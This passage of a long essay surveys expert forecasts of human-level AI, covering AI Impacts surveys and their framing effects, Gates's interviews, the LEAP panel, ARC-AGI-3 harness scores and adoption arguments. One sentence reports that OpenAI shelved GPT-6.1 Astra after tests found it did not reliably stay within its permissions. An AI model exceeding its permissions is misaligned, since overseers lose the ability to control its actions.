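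Gates described an AI with the cognitive abilities to replace people in all current jobs, including chief executive and scientist. Gates then asked whether this would ever happen and, if so, when. The answers below count each person once.

| Answer in early 2022 | People |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 19 |
| In 50 to 200 years | 24 |
| In more than 200 years | 9 |
| A very wide range | 20 |
| Never | 21 |
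| No usable answer | 4 |

So 54 of the 93 who answered thought it was more than 50 years away or would never happen. They were much more sceptical than the authors AI Impacts surveyed from the same two conferences in 2016, who gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within about 45 years. The samples and definitions differ, but part of the gap may come from the wording. Asking when something will happen, instead of how likely it is by a given year, encourages people who think it unlikely to answer "never".

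Answers of "never" were also not very firm. Thirty people said "never" at some point in the conversation, and nine of them also gave a date. In the four cases that Gates's team checked, the date came later, so these people had probably changed their minds as they talked. Gates argued with interviewees. When they thought that creativity put human-level AI out of reach, for example, Gates would reply that evolution had produced humans.

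The commonest reason for "never" was that people couldn't see it coming from current progress. In an early talk on the results, Gates (2022), in *Risks from Advanced AI June 2022*, listed several others:

- Deep learning won't get there, so the field needs a paradigm shift.
- A machine would need a body, and perhaps a childhood something like ours.
- Human biology or creativity is special in a way that engineers can't reproduce.
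- Researchers would first have to understand fully how the brain works.

Most interviewees hadn't thought about AI 50 years ahead, and many told Gates the question was very difficult. A researcher can know a great deal about why robots drop things without having a considered opinion about AI in 2070. This seems important for reading the surveys, because the obstacles she describes deserve more weight than a year she comes up with on the spot.

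The interviews ended about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of the interviewees who worked on natural language processing, the field that deals with language models, gave a date within 50 years. They were a small group, but their answers cast some doubt on the idea that the specialists closest to a technology are the best judges of how far it will go.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic and universities such as Princeton. The researchers' predictions agreed up to the point where AI agents become "autonomous AI developers" and diverged after it. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that explosive growth would follow. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of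 AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so scepticism about the speed of progress evidently did not rule out concern. Comparing these interviews with Gates's can't show how opinion has changed, because Field and colleagues sought out prominent people and Gates drew most names at random.

The academics' doubt has some support from forecasters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%, though estimates rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. The report also explains why research might be hard to automate: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it takes them a long time to learn whether a new algorithm helped.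 Six years of progress in two would be three times the normal pace. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was already about double the normal pace, so 8% now looks low.

### Arguments about the kind of machine

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has left Meta to start his own company. He calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks text captures little of the world. A small child learns from watching and touching that an unsupported cup falls, and can use this to plan. LeCun wants machines to learn a similar model of what their actions will cause, and he doubts that training them to predict words will produce one.

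According to the AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI, a machine that learns only from text misses the everyday knowledge that writers leave out because they assume readers share it, and watching videos doesn't teach a machine how to act. Three quarters of the respondents on this topic agreed that embodiment matters for the future of AI research, although AAAI warns that they were self-selected. But the chapter's contributors saw "no intrinsic obstacles" to embodied agents with human-level performance, and they didn't consider a body strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect.

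LeCun's argument still holds for physical tasks, which HLMI includes. Hassabis himself said in January 2026 that robotics was still a long way off. The argument has become much weaker for desk work. Models trained mostly on text and code now write most of the code at the companies that build them, which no one would have expected from a strict version of the argument.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who sat on the AAAI panel, has a more technical objection. He told Live Science that current approaches all train "large feedforward circuits". In such a circuit, information passes through a fixed number of layers to produce an answer. If each layer could follow a chain of connected stones on a Go board for one more stone, a circuit with 50 layers could not follow a longer chain unless it had memorised that shape. Russell concludes that these circuits have to be enormous,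 work rather like a lookup table and leave gaps. He thinks this is why ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

This objection is weaker now that some models reason at length instead of answering in a single pass. They write down an intermediate step, read it back in and continue from there, so they can follow a chain of reasoning for as long as they have room to write. Each step still comes from a circuit that may have gaps, and Russell could well be right that strange, isolated failures will persist.

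In the same interview, Russell described the gains since GPT-4 as "incremental and expensive", and Live Science took the absence of GPT-5 as one sign that progress was stalling. It was fair to call the gains expensive, but the view that progress was slowing now looks wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

### Generalisation and the ARC-AGI tests

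Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks do well on cases resembling their training data and fail unpredictably on others. Like AAAI's respondents on reasoning, he wants to combine these networks with symbolic methods. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

François Chollet designed a test around a similar worry. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), written when he was at Google, he argued that a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve it with enough practice data. He thinks a better measure is how efficiently a system learns something new. His ARC-AGI puzzles show a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the tests.

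Its third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must discover by experiment what the moves do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on how many moves the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans could solve every game, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

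For a few months, until other models scored much higher, this looked like strong evidence for Chollet's view. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on the first version of the test, according to Zvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, but its preview version got 0.37% on the third. Hardly anything the model had learned from the first version's coloured grids carried over to the third version's games. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.16% on the third version in July, and the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on 3 September.

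Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, and people have argued since about which score counts. The scores differ because the foundation used two harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees and remembers, and passes on its moves. The foundation got 62.7% with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It got 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which has features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The Next Web's headline was *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The foundation regards 62.7% as the like-for-like figure and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

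62.7% is clearly the right number for comparing Astra with Opus 5. It's less clear which number to use for judging what AI can do, since people may take notes during a hard game and still get credit for solving it. It seems fair to count OpenAI's features if they help with any long task, but if engineers had tuned them to this kind of game, the score would partly reflect the engineers' intelligence. Either way, the best score rose from under 1% to more than 60% in less than six months, so the claim that LLM-based systems can't cope with unfamiliar problems has become much harder to defend.

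A narrower claim still holds. A high score in September doesn't show how Astra would do on a fourth version of the test, of a kind its developers had never seen. Companies can train their models on similar games once they know what the test looks like, so the very low scores from March are a better guide to how it would do.

The 37-point difference between the two harnesses is also relevant to continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. Karpathy considers its absence one of the biggest gaps. A company normally fixes a model's internal settings when training ends. If a user corrects the model on Monday, the model will have lost the correction by Tuesday unless a program saves a note and shows it to the model again. A new employee gets better at the job over months, mostly without writing anything down.

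Astra's result suggests that good note-keeping can make up for a lot of this within one task. It is weaker evidence that notes can replace months of experience in a particular hospital or law firm, where much of what people learn is hard to put into words. This looks like the strongest argument based on abilities that AI lacks, but a single good idea could overturn it, so it doesn't by itself support a date decades away.

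### Mistakes on long tasks

Even a system with every human ability would be of limited use if it kept making mistakes. The usual argument is that errors accumulate. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then

P = p^n

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing a 100-step task without a mistake. To raise that chance to 95%, it could make only one mistake in about 2,000 steps. Karpathy, drawing on his time at Tesla, similarly argued that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the start, and that each additional nine of reliability (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before.

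The formula assumes that nobody notices and fixes mistakes. If the model catches and fixes nine in ten, the effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. A coding agent can run its code and see it crash, but an agent that writes a marketing plan gets no such signal for months. This would explain why models now complete very long software jobs but do much worse on work that is hard to check.

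Evidence from 2026 fits that pattern. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", but more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, but sceptics would have predicted this combination of competent engineering and poor judgement.

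Reliability also includes staying within instructions. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). AAAI's chapter on factuality and trustworthiness had noted in 2025 that most scientists were pessimistic about solving such problems soon, and that pessimism has mostly held up. But the length of task at which models become unreliable has grown very fast, so anyone who cites unreliability to support a date in the 2040s needs a reason to think that the growth will stop.

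### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton accept that AI may become very capable but expect its effects to take decades. A laboratory invents a method, companies turn it into products, and then millions of people have to change how they work, which is by far the slowest step. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first because they put them where the steam engine had stood. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the new machines. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, another member of the AAAI panel, told Live Science that big technological advances in the past took 10 to 20 years to show big returns.

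A good deal of recent evidence supports their view. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that the share of large firms scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of firms seeing any effect on profits stayed at 37%. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, it would take about ten years to reach 80%.

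Spending on AI has grown much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, so some customers evidently find the products worth paying for well before their effects show up in national statistics.

People who expect rapid change also dispute the comparison with electric motors. An AI that could do everything a remote employee does would fit into the existing organisation as a new hire does and, unlike a motor, could help reorganise it. Nobody has such a system yet, so slow adoption of today's assistants, which need supervision, is weak evidence about how fast firms would adopt a real substitute for staff. Rules, liability and customers who prefer to deal with a person would still slow adoption, especially in medicine and law.

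None of this is evidence about when human-level AI will exist. A machine would count as HLMI even if no one had bought it, and someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could consistently accept Hassabis's date of 2028. The argument matters for predictions about jobs and the economy, where readers are most likely to see the phrase "decades away".

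## What surveys of published AI researchers have found

The claim that researchers expect human-level AI to take decades usually comes from surveys by AI Impacts. It has run four since 2016, and they are the best record of what published AI researchers expect. The date researchers predict has moved much earlier, mostly since 2022. It also varies greatly with the wording of the question, so any single year taken from these surveys is much less reliable than it looks in a headline.

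### Four surveys in eight years

For the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, and 352 replied. The 2022 survey drew on the same two conferences, and the next two surveys drew on six conferences and journals. AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. Respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labour, and some narrower achievements, then say how they think advanced AI will affect society. The 2023 survey covered 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing songs that could pass for Taylor Swift's, and each person forecast four of them.

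| Survey | Replies (share of those contacted) | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 counted | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for December 2024 come from Portfolio, which reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and excluded replies from people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio also gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, while Sandkühler and colleagues give 2060, probably because of rounding. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years, which gives 2059 counting from the year 2022 and about 2059.5 counting from that summer, when people answered.

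In 2016 researchers estimated that HLMI was 45 years away, and at the end of 2024 they estimated 18 years. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 are due to researchers changing their forecasts. About two thirds of that change happened between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, and forecasts had hardly moved before then. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ran a separate survey in late 2019 and got a date of 2060, using a slightly easier definition that required machines to do "every or almost every task". They also surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again. That group's combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change may be noise.

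The sudden drop in 2023 doesn't seem to come from surveying researchers from more conferences. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML made up 58% of the 2023 sample, and their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample. Chance is also a very unlikely explanation, according to a statistical test on half of the answers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 a few months later, which gave researchers good reason to reconsider.

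Oddly, though, the researchers changed their minds much more about HLMI than about specific tasks. For the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within about a decade, so their dates could not have moved 13 years earlier, as the HLMI date did. But if researchers based their HLMI date on when they expected machines to manage particular tasks, one would expect the two to move more closely together.

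### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of two versions of the question. Some estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the rest estimate the chance that HLMI will exist by three set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

The curve that AI Impacts fits to each person's three points is a gamma distribution. Under this distribution, the chance that HLMI arrives around *t* years from now is proportional to

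t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. Adding up these chances from today to year *t* gives F(t), the probability that HLMI has arrived by then. The fitting consists of finding the *k* and *θ* that bring F(t) close to the three answers. AI Impacts does this for every respondent and then averages the curves year by year.

Three invented respondents show how it works. Ana expects HLMI early and puts the chance at 10% within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. Boris names 20, 60 and 140 years for the same probabilities. Chen gets the version with set dates, and answers 10% for 10 years ahead, 30% for 20 and 80% for 50. A shape of *k* = 2 suits all three, and the cumulative curve then has a fairly simple form:

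F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) · e^(−t/θ)

Ana's *θ* is 6 years, Boris's is 36 and Chen's is 17.5. Chen's curve misses her answers by up to about two percentage points, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't always fit three points exactly.

| Years ahead | Ana | Chen | Boris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 11% | 3% | 21% |
| 25 | 92% | 42% | 15% | 50% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 78% | 40% | 73% |

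Averaging the three people's forecast curves gives a 50% chance in 25 years. Their individual 50% dates are 10, 29 and 60 years away. The mean of those dates is 33 years and the median is 29, both later than the combined forecast.

The method has a larger effect on the early years. The average for ten years ahead is 21%, although two of the three respondents put the chance at 11% or less. Ana's high estimate raises the average a lot, and Boris's low one can't lower it as much because a probability can't go below zero. Similarly, when the combined forecast in a real survey gives a 10% chance of HLMI within four years, part of that 10% may come from a minority of researchers who think HLMI is very close.

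A gamma curve also reaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view, common among Gates's interviewees, that HLMI will never come. Someone with that view would have to answer the first version of AI Impacts' question by naming a year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving, or skip the question.

Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to see how much these choices matter. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduced his report in December 2024, along with open-source code that lets anyone try other choices. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass exactly through each person's answers, which made little difference to the result. He also took the median probability for each year instead of the mean, though he wasn't sure this was better. In the example above, the median would follow Chen's curve, with a 50% chance within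 29 years and an 11% chance within ten.

His most important change, merging the answers about tasks with those about occupations, lowered the forecast for 2048 from about 50% to 20%. The forecast evidently depends far more on which question researchers are asked than on which curve is fitted to their answers.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts assigns the two versions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have similar opinions on average and give about the same date. But Sandkühler and colleagues report that in 2023, respondents who had to name a year reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040, after 17 years, while those who had to give probabilities for set dates reached it in 2057, after 34 years. The second version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

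This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. Nobody has established why it happens here. People may take the set dates as a hint about what answer is reasonable, so respondents asked about 50 years from now may start to think of HLMI as something that takes about 50 years. Respondents who have to name the year by which HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving get no such hint, and have to think about how early it could come.

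The 17-year difference between the two versions is larger than the 13 or 14 years between Hassabis's date and the researchers' 2042. If they differed by the same proportion in December 2024, one would have given about 2037 and the other about 2050. There is no strong reason to prefer either version, so combining them is sensible enough, but the result is a compromise between two quite different dates.

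The change in forecasts between surveys is more trustworthy than the forecast dates themselves. If the wording distorts the answers by about the same amount each time, comparing surveys mostly cancels the distortion. Even the later of the two dates in the 2023 survey was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined forecast in 2022.

The surveys also allow an estimate that doesn't depend on asking anyone for a date. Respondents say how long they have worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. Suppose someone has seen 35% of the distance covered in ten years. At the same pace, the remaining 65% would take

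10 × 65/35 ≈ 19 years

The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, or 2042. Each projection covers only the respondent's own area, and the slowest area might take much longer than the typical one. However, the calculation assumes a constant pace, while 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said that it had been faster in the first half. Taken together, a date in the early 2040s looks reasonable as a projection of steady progress. These figures are little help in judging whether progress will stay steady, which is the question that divides researchers from the company heads.

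In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents to assess an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in both years was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years.

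Published researchers evidently don't dismiss the mechanism behind the short forecasts. But these questions concern acceleration after HLMI, while Clark and the AI Futures Project expect AI to speed up research well before machines can do every task. A respondent who had never considered this earlier acceleration would give a late date for HLMI and still find an intelligence explosion plausible.

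### Tasks and occupations

Asking researchers about occupations instead of tasks changes their forecasts far more than asking for probabilities instead of years. It moved the forecast date by 56 years in December 2024, 69 years in 2023 and more than a century in 2022.

If an occupation is only a set of tasks, full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. The 2023 respondents instead gave full automation a lower chance, even for the near future. Their combined forecast reached 10% for HLMI in 2027 but not until 2037 for full automation.

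The two questions also differ in that only the one about HLMI told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This probably explains little of the gap, since respondents would have to think a halt to science rather likely for it to delay their date by most of a century. The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before forecasting full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific physical work, such as delivering a baby at home, probably makes automating "all occupations" seem harder than "every task" seems to someone imagining a very clever computer.

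The most likely explanation is that few respondents have a settled date in mind, so they work one out when AI Impacts asks, and their answer depends on what the question makes them think about. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. These dates still have some value because they draw on researchers' knowledge of the field. But if a different question can move the group's date by half a century, its members can't be very sure of 2042. The surveys are decent evidence that most researchers did not think human-level AI was imminent, but poor evidence for 2042 over, say, 2035 or 2060.

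It isn't obvious which of the two dates to trust more, and quoting only one leaves out half of what the researchers said. The HLMI date is close to the projection from past progress. Sandkühler and colleagues point out that the date for full automation was later than the other judgement-based forecasts they reviewed, but the people who gave it had spent some time thinking about particular jobs first, and more thought should usually lead to a better answer.

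### How widely individuals differ

Very different groups can have the same average of 50%. The average is 50% if a thousand researchers each give HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042, and also if half of them are certain it will have arrived by then and the other half are certain it won't have. In the invented example, the average at 25 years was 50%, but the three people's probabilities were 92%, 42% and 15%.

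Sandkühler and colleagues plot a random selection of individual respondents' curves behind the average, and the curves vary so much that the average describes few of them well. AI Impacts comments on the chart that individuals "disagreed a lot". Since HLMI can arrive only once, many of these forecasts must be badly wrong. The average could still be fairly accurate, as averages of many rough guesses sometimes are, but only if the errors aren't all in the same direction.

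The chart also has a narrow shaded band around the average, which is a 95% confidence interval. It shows how much the average might have differed if other researchers from the same population had answered, not how closely the respondents agreed. The band became narrower in 2023 because more people took part. Such an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of respondents, so nearly four times as many people make it about half as wide, even if they disagree as much as before.

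### Since December 2024

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the latest results in September 2026, 21 months after the respondents answered, so they had not seen GPT-5 or any later model. The forecast date for human-level AI had moved five years earlier in the fourteen months before they answered. If it had kept moving at that rate, it would have reached about 2034 by November 2026. At the slower rate of 2016 to 2022, it would still be 2042. A new survey might well produce a date in the 2030s, but this is guesswork until someone runs one.

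The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, conducted online from 1 to 9 October 2026, is much more recent but much weaker evidence. According to Playtech, 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, in addition to the 22.3% who said it already exists. In total, two thirds thought AGI would exist by 2031. The median date falls between 2029 and 2031, more than a decade before 2042.

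Some of this difference may reflect a real change of opinion, since a lot happened in those two years. But 22.3% of 103 is only 23 people. Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 30%. Respondents needed only to have published or contributed to work on AI, including unreviewed preprints. AI Impacts is much stricter about whom it invites.

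Respondents also seem to have read the questions loosely. Twenty-seven of them (26.2%) said that recursive self-improvement already exists. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes this as AI accelerating its own development with minimal human intervention. But Anthropic, which is well placed to know, says that its models don't work fully autonomously in any category of research it measured. If respondents read "AGI" just as loosely, it is not very surprising that a fifth of them said today's models have it.

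Of the 103 researchers in this small sample, 54 thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 thought that it already existed or would arrive within five years. Those numbers total 122, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. A few of them may have been confused, but the others presumably expect the breakthrough soon. The AAAI survey could not have shown this overlap because it had no question about dates.

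*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 34% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% chose faster progress. The questions were different, and the summer of 2026 gave researchers many new reasons to worry. Cybernews may also have reached a group that was already more worried. Its published percentages can't separate these explanations, or show whether its early dates for AGI come from a change of opinion or from a different set of people.

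## How much of the gap comes from who is asked

Rewording a question can change the same researchers' forecast by decades, so comparing two groups only makes sense if both answered the same question. In the few surveys where they did, profession makes surprisingly little difference to what people expect from AI. People at the leading AI companies seem to expect faster progress than others, but the surveys that include them are poorly suited to measuring how much faster.

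### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025 and plans to send it new questions every month for three years. According to the launch report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), little systematic work had been done on what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public believe about AI's future. The institute therefore recruited people near the top of several professions: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and influential people in AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

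| Group | Members at launch | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| Industry | 76 | 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 professors |
| AI policy | 119 | Staff of think tanks and similar bodies, such as RAND and Brookings |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Accurate forecasters in earlier geopolitical tournaments |
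| General public | About 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in earlier studies, weighted to match the US population |

Only about 6% of the 339 experts worked for one of the five leading companies, one of which, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. Nearly three quarters of the industry group worked elsewhere. LEAP is therefore much better suited to comparing professions than to comparing those companies' staff with everyone else.

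In spring 2026 the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Both years assume AGI arrives this century, so they look earlier than they should next to other surveys. The experts' conditional forecast gives a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 turns these into 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. The multiplication is only approximate, because each figure is a median of separate answers, but it suggests that quoting "2050" alone makes the experts sound more confident than they were.

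Superforecasters used to be more cautious than experts. At LEAP's launch they expected less progress in 26% of forecasts and more in only 4%, with no clear difference in the rest. For example, the median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster thought 8%. By spring 2026 much of this difference had disappeared. The panelists forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

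The institute also has panelists rate AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. These averages cover only the 264 people in the two groups who answered both times, so the increases came from people changing their minds rather than from a change in who answered.

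### Differences between professions

The institute concluded that computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists did not differ systematically in their answers to LEAP's questions, which is a fair reading. It compared all six pairs of groups on 68 questions from the first three rounds, and 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is small, and because the same people answered all the questions, a group that happened to include unusual respondents could produce a whole cluster of chance differences.

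This goes against the popular beliefs that economists are sceptical about AI and that people in the industry are enthusiastic. But LEAP could easily have missed a modest gap between industry and academia, though it would probably have detected a large one. With 76 people in each of two groups, a standard test has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of a little under half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual answers are spread.

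LEAP's finding is good evidence that working in the technology industry doesn't by itself change people's forecasts much, but it is very weak evidence about the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading companies. The 20 panelists from those five companies make up about a quarter of the industry group. Even if they differed from other people in industry by a full standard deviation, which would be a very big difference, they would move the group's average by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a test would miss this more often than not.

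People within each profession disagree a great deal. The panelists estimated the chance that AI will substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Their field doesn't seem to explain the difference. A journalist who had called an economist would probably get a more different forecast from another economist than from a computer scientist.

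### The dispute over the scenarios

One of LEAP's questions drew public criticism. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and shortens years of research to days or weeks.

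A critic objected to the question in an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, book a family's holiday as well as a good travel agent, and control a household robot that makes coffee. The critic thought this was already close to AGI. The question included no scenario in which progress stalls, so respondents might have taken the slow one as the minimum a sensible person would expect and raised their other estimates to match.

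One of LEAP's authors, writing in a personal capacity, replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so anyone who expected stagnation could choose the slow scenario. Some panelists had complained that this scenario described what AI could already do. The author defended the short list as a compromise, because more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and added that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes.

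The critic was probably wrong about how extreme the slow scenario was. Within months of this exchange, Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was well over eight hours, although this was on METR's tasks, not freelance jobs. The critic's point about design is stronger, because a respondent can understand what "best match" means and still be influenced by the choices offered. That influence would affect every profession, so it can't explain a difference between them, but it could hide one by pulling everyone's answers closer together.

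The critic also objected that the launch report had presented the predicted percentages as probabilities. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance of rapid progress, in which case 90% of the panel would choose "rapid", and a 40% chance of slower progress, in which case only 10% would. On average, she expects 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% of the panel to choose it. But if she simply names the most likely result, she will write 90%, and readers can't work out from that figure that she thinks rapid progress is 60% likely. The institute accepted the criticism and by early December 2025 had reworded its results as predictions of what panelists would say.

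The spring 2026 AGI forecast doesn't have this problem. Its panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree, which is an ordinary forecast of an event, instead of choosing between prepared scenarios.

### Other comparisons between researchers

In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than company researchers were. This is compatible with LEAP's result, because the company researchers they interviewed came from the leading AI companies, while most of LEAP's industry group worked elsewhere. Explosive growth is also a more extreme outcome than most of what LEAP covers, and people may agree about the next five years while disagreeing about what happens once AI can do research. With so few interviews, the difference is weak evidence, but it is a reason to run a proper survey.

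In an earlier survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found two clusters of opinion. Experts in one saw AI as a tool that people can control, while those in the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety research. The survey was about risk, not when human-level AI will arrive, but it suggests that experts' views may depend on what they have read as well as who employs them.

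AI Impacts also compared the risk estimates of industry and academic respondents to its 2023 survey. It reports that the median answer in each group put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5% or more. The two medians could still differ, and a person's estimate of the danger is a poor guide to when they expect human-level AI.

Forecasts in AI Impacts' data differ much more by where people studied. In its 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. In 2023 the group who had studied in Asia again expected it earlier. The 44-year gap in 2016 is between researchers who publish at the same conferences, and it is about three times as large as the gap between Hassabis's forecast and the researchers' forecast of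 2042. Differences in knowledge or money can't easily explain it, so a difference between company staff and academics need not come from either.

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups and compared their answers about when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They published the survey as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

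| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
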